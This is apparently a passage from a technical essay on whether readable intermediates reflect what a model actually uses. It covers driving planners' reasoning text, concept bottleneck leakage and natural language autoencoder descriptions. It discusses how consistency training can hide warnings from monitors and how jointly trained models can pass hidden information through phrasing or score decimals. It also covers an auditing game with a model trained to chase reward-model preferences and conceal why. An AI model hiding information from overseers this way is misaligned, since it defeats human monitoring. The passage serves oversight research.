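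The same counts raise a doubt about whether the text was controlling the path. The Pinocchio planner's path responded suitably in 21 scenes, but its text earned full marks in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path reacted well although the text hadn't clearly identified the hazard and a response to it. Some of those texts may have been vague but still sufficient to make the car brake. Where they weren't, the hazard affected the path without going through the text, which the causal definition rules out.

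In the opposite test, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to erase objects that the models had given as reasons. The new explanations consistently dropped the missing object, but the new paths didn't always match them. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had nudged right for a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left for a different vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

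### When the contradictions disappear

An overseer can treat a contradiction between a model's explanation and its path as a warning. Among the 100 sound explanations that Yu and colleagues studied, 26 came with a path that didn't match. Of those 26 paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The best version of an automatic monitor that compared the text with the path, using a map of the lanes, caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. Monitors that didn't use the text caught at most 4 of the unsafe paths.

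Training for consistency could remove this warning in two ways. Suppose it eliminated all 26 mismatches. If it changed the paths to fit the explanations, most of the 7 unsafe paths among them should disappear, because the annotators had already judged the stated manoeuvres safe. If it changed the explanations to fit the paths, all 9 unsafe paths would remain, but an overseer looking for contradictions would find none. The share of unsafe paths among the consistent outputs would rise from about 3% to 9%.

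Pinocchio's reward gives some protection against the second outcome because E1 and E2 penalize text that doesn't fit the image, and the path-error term penalizes bad driving. Other rewards give less protection. *WorkDrive* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning stage that multiplies a format score by the agreement between the declared steering direction and the curvature of the path. A planner that declares a left turn and turns left gets the full score under that formula even if it should have turned right.

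Rewarding agreement may also make the path depend more on the text. If GRPO's samples for one scene contain different written decisions, a path computed from the images alone can't match all of them, so the planner can get a higher reward by using its own text. But it can also get a higher reward by writing the same decision every time, which doesn't require the path to depend on the text.

Alpamayo offers some hope that training can make a driving model's path depend more on its written reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that replacing the reasoning text had 3 to 5 times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on the earlier Alpamayo R1. They credit the reinforcement learning used in version 1.5 to improve agreement between reasoning and path. But version 1.5 also had a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

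After the planner is trained with Pinocchio, a contradiction between its reasoning and its path is still a good reason to distrust the output. But the absence of a contradiction is weaker evidence that the output can be trusted than it was before training, because the planner was rewarded partly for avoiding contradictions that Pinocchio could detect. To keep contradictions useful as a warning, a developer could reserve some consistency checks for monitoring and never use them, or a model trained on their labels, as a reward.

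## Concept models whose readable scores carry hidden information

In the driving models, side inputs let the path depend on information that the text didn't contain. A *concept bottleneck model* has no side input. Its upstream model might take a photograph of a bird and score it from 0 to 1 on each of a fixed list of named concepts, such as "black wings" or "pointed beak". Its downstream model predicts the species from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which named the design, describes the prediction as relying on the input "entirely through the bottleneck".

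People can read the scores almost as easily as a caption. A score of 0.95 for "black wings" seems to mean that the model is nearly sure the wings are black. Someone who disagrees can *intervene* by overwriting the score and seeing whether the predicted species changes.

But the design only restricts how information reaches the downstream model, not what information the scores contain. *Leakage* is information in the scores that the concepts' names don't account for, and it gives the downstream model more information than a person gets from reading the same scores.

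### Three ways to train the two models

Write x for the image, c for the true yes/no values of the concepts, and y for the right answer. Let g be the upstream model and h the downstream one. Developers train them in three ways:

- *Independent training* teaches g to predict c from x, and separately teaches h to predict y from the true values c.
- *Sequential training* teaches g in the same way, then teaches h to predict y from g's scores.
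- *Joint training* teaches both at once by minimizing L(h(g(x)), y) + λ L(g(x), c), where L measures error and λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the answer.

Joint training rewards the upstream model for any score that helps with the answer, whether or not the score reflects the named concept. Sequential training removes that reward, but the downstream model can still learn to use any information the scores happen to contain. Under independent training, the downstream model learns only from true yes/no values, so it can't learn to use the information in small differences between scores. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that the model must later work with imperfect scores, which it never saw in training.

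On one of the two tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, joint training had an error of 0.199, compared with 0.240 for independent and 0.243 for sequential training. Leakage may explain part of that advantage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes models with only one concept each. The jointly trained models made far smaller errors than a predictor that received the concept's true value, so their single score must have carried information beyond the concept. The independent and sequential models did about as well as that predictor, which suggested that leakage would stop if the upstream model never learned about the answer.

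### Odd or even, from scores for two missing digits

That turned out to be too optimistic. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used sequential training to teach a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The model had only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits.

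Both true concept values were now "no" for every image, so a predictor that received them would have to guess and would be right 50% of the time. The downstream model, which received the scores instead, was right 69% of the time.

The scores carry extra information because of how the upstream model computes them. The score for "4", for example, depends on how far an image lies from the model's boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it partly reflects where the image lies among all the others. Mahinpei and colleagues found the direction in which the images varied most. An image's position along that direction alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy, and it correlated with the scores for "4" (−0.72) and "5" (−0.67).

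Suppose one image scores 0.002 and 0.004 on the two concepts, while another scores 0.0005 and 0.001. A person would correctly read both as "neither a 4 nor a 5". But the downstream model can learn that the first pattern occurs more often with even digits, even though nobody trained the upstream model to pass this information on.

The result also gives a minimum for the size of the leak. By the data-processing inequality, the scores must contain at least as much information about odd and even as the model's answers do. For two equally likely classes, 69% accuracy requires at least

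1 − H(0.69) ≈ 0.11 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

All of this is leakage, because the true concept values contain no information about the answer.

Joint training can produce much larger leaks. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two facts determine the answer when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the third, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%. (The paper gives a ceiling of about 83%, but its own predictor got 75% from the true values.) The jointly trained model scored over 90% when λ was small, because each of its two concept scores also carried information about the third fact.

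### Measuring the leak

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. For the missing digits, leakage is 69 − 50 = 19 points. The measure is easy to understand, but it can miss a leak when a model gets some concepts wrong and makes up for it with leaked information, because the model's accuracy may still be below the best possible from the true concepts.

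Information measures avoid this problem by comparing the contents of the scores with the contents of the true concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where ĉ stands for the scores and H for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on the true concepts and the scores, then measure how much the second reduces the uncertainty.

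They tested the measure mainly on artificial data with known amounts of leakage. In nearly all set-ups, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell. They were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for true leakage. The measure therefore seems better at comparing models than at certifying that a model has no leakage.

Two other measures from 2025 look at individual concepts. *Concept-task leakage* is how much more information a score carries about the answer than the concept's true value does:

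I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y), averaged over concepts

*Interconcept leakage* is how much more information two scores carry about each other than the true values do:

I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ), averaged over pairs

For example, scores for "black wings" and "pointed beak" should be related only as much as those features occur together in real birds. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four designs, with one training run each.

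| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The second and third designs represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which leaves more room for other information, and they leaked about twice as much into the task. The energy-based model predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, and only for that reason does its leakage look almost perfect. A safety team that chose the design with the lowest leakage would get the one whose concepts explain the least. These measures are useful only after somebody has checked that the answer comes from the concepts.

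### A penalty for everything except the concept

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage occurs because training requires each internal number to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, the number for "black wings" could encode the entire image and still meet the training requirement.

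Their solution is to add a penalty on

I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ)

where zⱼ is the internal number for concept j. This is the information zⱼ contains about the image beyond the true value of the concept. If it is zero, then two black-winged birds can't get systematically different numbers for "black wings", however different they are otherwise. For a yes/no concept, the method sets a target of +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and penalizes the squared distance from the target. It also adds random noise to the number, which should help to drown out any small differences that remain.

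To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant facts out of the concept list. In MPI3D, a set of object images, the task was to identify an object's shape, and no concept covered its horizontal position. The "leak" columns below show how much the internal numbers reduced uncertainty about the omitted facts, beyond what the true concepts revealed. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MPI3D leak | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leak | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Birds leak | Birds accuracy |
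|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 35.0 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| With weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| With medium penalty | 6.7 | 46.0 | 18.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| With strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The MPI3D results should worry an overseer most. The ordinary concept bottleneck model identified every concept correctly and was right about the shape 99.9% of the time. When the strong penalty removed the leak, accuracy fell to 24.9%, so most of the right answers had depended on information that no concept named. An overseer who saw the perfect concept scores and nearly perfect answers would naturally conclude that the concepts explained the answers.

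The penalty worked much less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where it reduced the leak by only about one percentage point while accuracy fell by about three. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the leak completely is still difficult for varied data. So far, their method creates a real bottleneck for simple generated images but not for photographs.

Leakage also affects interventions. When somebody corrects a concept, the software usually replaces the concept's internal number with a typical high or low value, which erases any leaked information in that number. An accurate correction can therefore make the answer worse. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary concept bottleneck models. An overseer can use this as a test, since a model that does worse when its concepts are right was probably relying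 on something else.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a different penalty and reports both less leakage and higher accuracy. This is possible when the named concepts are enough for the task. But the method is meant to preserve whatever in the concept representation helps predict the answer, which includes the most useful leaked information.

### Rounding the scores to yes or no

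A simpler remedy is to round each score before passing it to the downstream model. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, repeated the odd-or-even test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Accuracy was 67.3% with the original scores and 50.5% with rounded ones, so rounding removed the leak.

If every rounded score is correct, the scores are identical to the true concepts and can't contain any other information. Any leak that remains after rounding has to be in the mistakes. For example, an upstream model might wrongly report a pointed beak whenever it sees a particular species. A person with the image could catch that mistake, but nobody can check whether an unrounded score of 0.002 should have been 0.0005.

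A downstream model can still get more information from correct yes/no values than a reader can. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with meaningless concepts, each recording only which side of a random boundary an image's pixel values fell on. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, using images of 0, 1, 6 and 7. Accuracy was 55.8% with one yes/no concept, 65.3% with two, and 78.3% with a hundred. With a hundred graded scores, it was 92.4%.

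Makonnen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that yes/no concepts leak too, although more weakly. By their own measure, correct yes/no values wouldn't count as leaking, because the information would be in the true concepts. This is still a problem for the reader, because a long list of answers can together identify something that no single answer reveals. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes this as leakage through irrelevant concepts.

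The amount of accuracy lost to rounding depends on how much the named concepts cover. Almudévar and colleagues also tested two designs that pass on only yes/no values. On MPI3D, both scored 24.2%, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary concept bottleneck model. They scored 68.9% and 62.3% on CIFAR-10, against 73.8% for the ordinary model, and 75.5% and 73.5% on birds, against 77.6%. On a set of animal photographs, one did slightly better than the ordinary model.

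Rounding also removes information about real uncertainty. In one of Lockhart and colleagues' artificial datasets, the concept couldn't be determined for points in one of the two classes, so a score near 0.5 was a good sign that a point belonged to that class. Rounding cut accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. The researchers raised it to 95.2% by running the upstream model repeatedly with random parts switched off, rounding each result and averaging them. On a second dataset, where the concepts were only slightly ambiguous, the same method reached 59.5%, compared with 99.5% for unrounded scores, though some of that 99.5% may have come from leakage.

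### The case for keeping some leakage

Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is therefore necessary. If a model has to recognize reptiles but has no concept for "scales", the image contains information about the answer that the true concepts lack:

I(y; x | c) > 0

A model without leakage can't use this information, so it will be less accurate.

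Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Both assume that each concept's representation has a part that an intervention changes and a remainder, with r standing for all the remainders together. *Sufficiency* means that r contains the information about the answer y that is in the input x but missing from the named concepts c, so I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). *Localization* means that everything a concept contributes to the answer is in the part that an intervention changes. Corrections can then work without erasing the leaked information. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values.

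The main test used photographs of 200 bird species, with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model also passed 500 unnamed numbers to its downstream model. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with almost no leakage. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the other model's, and correcting these scores improved its answers. Without the extra penalty, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

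This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin interventions, and a builder who needs accuracy has a strong reason to allow it. The case for allowing it is weaker when the goal is oversight, because the 500 unnamed numbers are in effect a side input that nobody can read. They probably account for the gap of nearly 26 points in accuracy between the two models.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But this confuses describing the whole scene with accounting for what the model used to decide. The scores of the model with 22 concepts and almost no leakage omit a lot about each bird, but they cover nearly everything the model used. That model is wrong more than half the time, and a reader can see why. The leaky model is right much more often, but its readable scores may leave out what decided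 the answer.

The paper's comparison of the models' weights doesn't settle this either. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each downstream model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, nearly as many as for two models without leakage (4.45). But the leaky model had 522 inputs, 500 of which were unnamed numbers. If each of the top five had a weight of 1, each unnamed number had a weight of 0.05, and all inputs were of similar size, the unnamed numbers could together contribute up to five times as much as the top five. A swap test, with the 500 numbers taken from another bird, would give better evidence.

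A network's response to corrections is also weaker evidence than it seems. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network that had never learned to match its internal numbers to concepts, and assigned some of those numbers to concepts. With the extra penalty in training, the network learned to respond when somebody set those numbers to the concepts' true values. This shows that a network can make good use of a correction, but not that its uncorrected answers depend on the concepts.

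The paper also sets aside the safety objections. It says leaked information may include shortcuts, which are patterns that work in training and fail elsewhere, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks. Yet a bird model could rely on the water in the background through its unnamed numbers, and its concept scores would look normal.

If a builder needs the extra information, it seems better to put it in a separate, declared channel than to leave it hidden in a named score, such as 0.83 for "black wings". The overseer then knows that the explanation is partial, which the score alone would not show, and can block the channel to see how much the answers depend on it.

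### From scores to sentences

Captions and plans are made of separate words, so they resemble rounded scores more than graded ones. But the choice between wordings with the same meaning can carry information, as in the delivery robot example, where the captioner's phrasing depended on whether the floor was wet. How far the results for concept scores apply to sentences is inferred here, not shown by experiment.

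If a caption involves ten independent choices between two equivalent wordings, such as "beside" or "next to", it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions and can carry up to 10 hidden bits. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so a downstream model could in principle identify the species from a caption that described only the branch the bird was sitting on. The leak would usually be much smaller in practice, because captioners choose words partly at random and the downstream model would have to learn what the choices meant.

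The risk seems to depend on which of the three kinds of training a system resembles. Cagliyan and colleagues' classifier learns from a frozen model's captions, which is like sequential training. The missing digits show that sequential training can leak information even when the upstream model is trained without the task. In Be My Eyes, the reasoner learned language from ordinary text rather than the perceiver's captions. This is closer to independent training, so the reasoner is less likely to pick up private meanings in the perceiver's phrasing. Training a captioner and its reader together on correct answers would be like joint training, and would reward both for developing such meanings.

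The equivalent of rounding for captions would be to allow only one standard sentence for each meaning, or to have a separate model reword every caption before the reader receives it. Rewording can also show whether a reader relied on the phrasing. Like rounding, either remedy would lose some useful information. For example, if the list of standard sentences had none about the floor, the robot would no longer learn from the caption that the floor was wet.

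## Descriptions of a model's activations that serve a machine reader but contain false claims

Researchers have trained language models to describe another model's *activations*, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at every layer for every token it reads. An overseer who could read activations might learn something that the model never wrote down, such as a suspicion that it was being tested.

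*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn an activation into English. The research was done at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An *autoencoder* learns to rebuild its input after passing it through a restricted code. In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), the code is ordinary text, which a person can read and from which a second model has to rebuild the activation. A description can let the second model rebuild the activation very accurately and still mislead the person.

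### From an activation to text and back

An NLA involves three models, which all start as copies of the same language model.

- The *target model* is the one under study, and its weights stay fixed. It reads some text, and the software saves its activation, h, at one token and one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network.
- The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder in it. The software puts h where the placeholder's own vector would go, and the verbalizer writes a description, T, of four or five short passages.
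- The *reconstructor* reads T, without the original text or the activation, and produces its best guess at the activation, ĥ.

The verbalizer is the upstream model here and the reconstructor the downstream one, with a strict text bottleneck between them. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns this directly, by adjusting its guesses towards the real activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's guess comes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

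FVE = 1 − (average squared error of ĥ) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text was no help.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it hasn't been trained on input where an activation takes the place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking" about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This "warm start" gave a score of 0.3–0.4, and joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty during joint training kept the verbalizer's writing close to its warm-start style.

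The warm start is important for keeping the text readable to humans. In early experiments without it, some runs ended in garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. The score doesn't reward text for being readable or true.

In one of the paper's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, repeatedly mentions a rabbit. The description also quotes the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

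### A description beside the decision

With X for the text that the target model reads and A for its answer, the layout is

X → h → A, and separately h → T → ĥ

No arrow runs from T to A, so the target model would give the same answer if the NLA's description were inaccurate, deleted or never generated. Experiments had to establish whether the actions of the robot arm and the driving models depended on the text, but here the design rules out that dependence.

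The model's answer also depends on activations from many tokens and layers, so even a perfect description of one activation would leave out most of what produces the answer.

Researchers can use edits to a description to change the model's output. In the couplet's description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two vectors, and added it to the target model's activation at the line break. When the added vector was large enough, the model ended the line on "mouse" or "house" instead of rhyming with "rabbit", though the method worked only about half the time and some of the new lines were odd. When they instead replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change.

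In a second test, the target model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and steered the model with the difference, and odd answers became much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme test, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Both tests show that the descriptions contain words related to something that affects the model's behaviour, but not that everything else in the descriptions is true.

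### Identifying an activation and explaining it

By the data-processing inequality, a good reconstruction proves that the text carries a lot of information about the activation. As with captions, though, the text can carry that information even if its sentences are false.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. A description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation, and the second explains what it does. If the reconstructor can rebuild the vector from the first clause alone, the second can be true, false or missing without affecting the score. They suggest replacing the second clause with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's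 social class. The score would change only as far as the new words happened to move the rebuilt vector. They compare the description to a witness's account that lets the police pick out a suspect but doesn't reveal what the suspect did.

Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the example is idealized. In the "reward" and "penalty" test, words about the activation's role clearly did move the reconstruction. They answer that the score depends on where such words move the vector, not on whether they are true. This is correct about the training objective, but in practice true words might usually move the vector closer to the right place, in which case they would indirectly tend to score higher. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

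*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a matching test on a released NLA. For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the verbalizer's description of an activation with descriptions of activations from eight other conversations, one at a time. The reconstructor turned every description into a vector. In all 320 comparisons, the vector from the activation's own description was closer to the real activation.

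Picking one description out of nine takes only log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of information, so getting the topic right will often be enough.

In the harder version, another model changed a single claim in the description, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright", and kept at least 96% of the words the same. In a sample of 35, the original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the result is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. A human overseer would presumably find the task harder still, because the reconstructor was comparing each description with the real activation, which a person can't read.

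A weakness of the experiment, however, is that Denamganaï assumes the verbalizer's original description is true and counts the edited one as false. If the original claim was also false, the experiment compared two falsehoods, and there was no reason to expect either to score better. Other researchers' counts of false claims suggest that this could have happened often. The result is therefore good evidence that changing a single claim hardly affects the reconstruction, but weaker evidence about the effect of true claims in particular.

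### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

When a false description produces a good reconstruction, the verbalizer and reconstructor may be using a private code. Because they train together, they could settle on phrasings that carry information the reconstructor can use but a person can't see, much as concept scores can hide information in their decimals. The *rewording test* checks for this by changing a description's wording, keeping its meaning, and giving the new version to the reconstructor. If the reconstruction score drops sharply, the information was in the phrasing.

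Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but that also removes content. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions, which did 2.1% as much damage as substituting another conversation's description.

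The most detailed results are in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), which tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. The scores run from 0 (no better than a mismatched reconstruction) to 1 (a perfect reconstruction).

| Change to the description | Score | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 | 83% |
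| Function words masked | 0.72 | 85% |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently relies on the content words and, to some extent, on their order. This suggests that the descriptions don't depend on private phrasing, at least in the NLAs tested. But the rewording test doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a paraphrase of a false statement is just as false. For example, a description that named the wrong king from the right dynasty would pass easily.

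The test could also miss a code that uses the content words themselves. Dingeto found such codes in a toy world of short stories. Software filled in each story's name, place, object, activity and ending, so the truth about every story was known. In one story, Mia was in the forest with a compass. The NLA described her "at the market carrying a mirror", and the reconstruction still scored 0.94. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, while changing the true name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor was depending on the false words, including a false activity, "paint", although the story hadn't mentioned any activity by the point where the activation came from.

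False words that mattered to the reconstruction appeared in all five runs with standard training. To check whether they were a private code, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had been trained separately. Changing the false words noticeably lowered the score in 53–89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8–23% with the second. The true claims kept their effect. A paraphrase that kept the word "mirror" would have left the code intact, so an overseer who suspects a private code should try a different reader as well as different wording. These were tiny toy models, and nobody has shown the same codes in an NLA for a large model.

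### Counting the false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their own descriptions contain false claims. They ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims, and checked each claim against the text. Claims about the broad theme were right most often, followed by claims about names, then claims about details. Most false claims were near misses. For example, the description of a passage on Korean historical records got the subject right but cited a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training.

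They also deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the score slightly favours true claims. But the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true, and all the claims tested were about the input text. Nobody could mark claims about the model's own thinking as true or false, because there was nothing to check them against.

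Based on these results, they advise readers to look for themes rather than details, to give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, and to confirm anything important by another method. Recurring claims were true more often. The advice is sensible, though recurrence can't rule out a mistake that the verbalizer makes consistently.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured a description's usefulness and its truth separately, using another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as the judge. For usefulness, the judge received only the description and answered questions such as what the topic was or which of ten continuations came next. For truth, the judge received the original text up to the point of the activation and marked each claim in the description as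 supported, contradicted or unsupported.

For the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the judge picked the right continuation 96.6–99.0% of the time, but 76.3–92.6% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example, from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that a real name was coming but gave three wrong names.

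These percentages probably overstate the falsehoods somewhat. The judge could mark a description as unsupported when it correctly reported a word the model was about to write, because the word wasn't in the text yet. The NLA for Opus 4.6 may also do better than those for smaller models. Even so, a reader who took the descriptions of these open models literally would be misled most of the time.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, false claims and badly written sentences increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, but they used different models and a different judge, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Neither group found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful. The warm start doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. In their review of earlier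 work, Lek and colleagues note that NLAs with different warm starts can reach similar reconstruction scores while differing in how plausible their descriptions are.

Dingeto's audit suggests why descriptions can score well despite containing so much invented detail. It changed 1,517 specific claims in the Qwen NLA's descriptions, one at a time, to false alternatives. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. This is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control with topics that the activation was known to contain, it detected them only 28% of the time. In a separate check, simple classifiers fitted to the activations recovered the gist of the text about three times as well as its specific facts, so much of the detail apparently isn't in the activation. The verbalizer has learned to write detailed descriptions, so it fills them with details from somewhere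 else, which have little effect on the reconstruction.

### Rewarding better descriptions

Lek and colleagues argue that part of the problem lies in asking for a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, always with length 1. A description that correctly narrows this to "left or right" is informative. But the average of left and right is zero, so it gives the reconstructor no better single guess. In general, the lowest expected squared error for a unit-length guess is

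2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. In this example μ is zero with or without the description, so the error is 2 either way and the verbalizer earns nothing for being informative.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the words "left or right" are enough to identify "right". If the copy had very little noise, the reconstructor could do without the text, so the reward adds up performance over many noise levels.

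The table compares Flow-NLA with the researchers' own NLAs trained in the ordinary way. The first two columns of figures give the judge's accuracy, averaged over 12 kinds of question about the source text. The last two give the share of claims that the text either didn't support or contradicted. All figures are percentages.

| Target model | Accuracy, ordinary NLA | Accuracy, Flow-NLA | Unsupported, ordinary NLA | Unsupported, Flow-NLA |
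|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7 | 80.3 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2 | 83.8 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The descriptions stayed about as useful and contained fewer unsupported claims. Most of this gain came from preventing the deterioration that ordinary training causes. Well over half of the claims were still unsupported, and the new reward doesn't depend on whether a claim is true.

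Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, instead changes how the target model is trained. Small classifiers are used to predict chosen facts from the model's activations during training, and the model is penalized when they fail. In the toy stories, new NLAs for models trained this way stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to about 45%.

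The classifier may be the more useful product. When newly fitted, it could check the verbalizer's claims against the activation, and it ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. There was no benefit for words outside the chosen list. The effect faded within a few hundred steps of further training if the penalty stopped, and developers can't add it to a finished model without more training.

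RECAP also shows that an accurate description may reveal little about a decision. The activation held the chosen facts, and they could be checked, but the model's behaviour barely changed when Dingeto altered that activation, so the model was hardly using them.

### Leads that auditors could check

Descriptions that contain false claims can still be useful if the claims are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs this way before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Early versions of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.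 They searched the training data and found such examples, so the finding didn't depend on every detail in the descriptions being correct.

In another case, the model had to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that, and a separate method that traces influences inside the network supported this. But the descriptions at the token where the model gave its answer also referred to deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive, because no earlier descriptions referred to deception. An overseer who saw only the description at the answer, and read it literally, might have reported that the model was lying.

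The best controlled evidence comes from an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed a *reward model*, the model that scores answers during training, would rate highly. It put chocolate in recipes, for example, and concealed the reason. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

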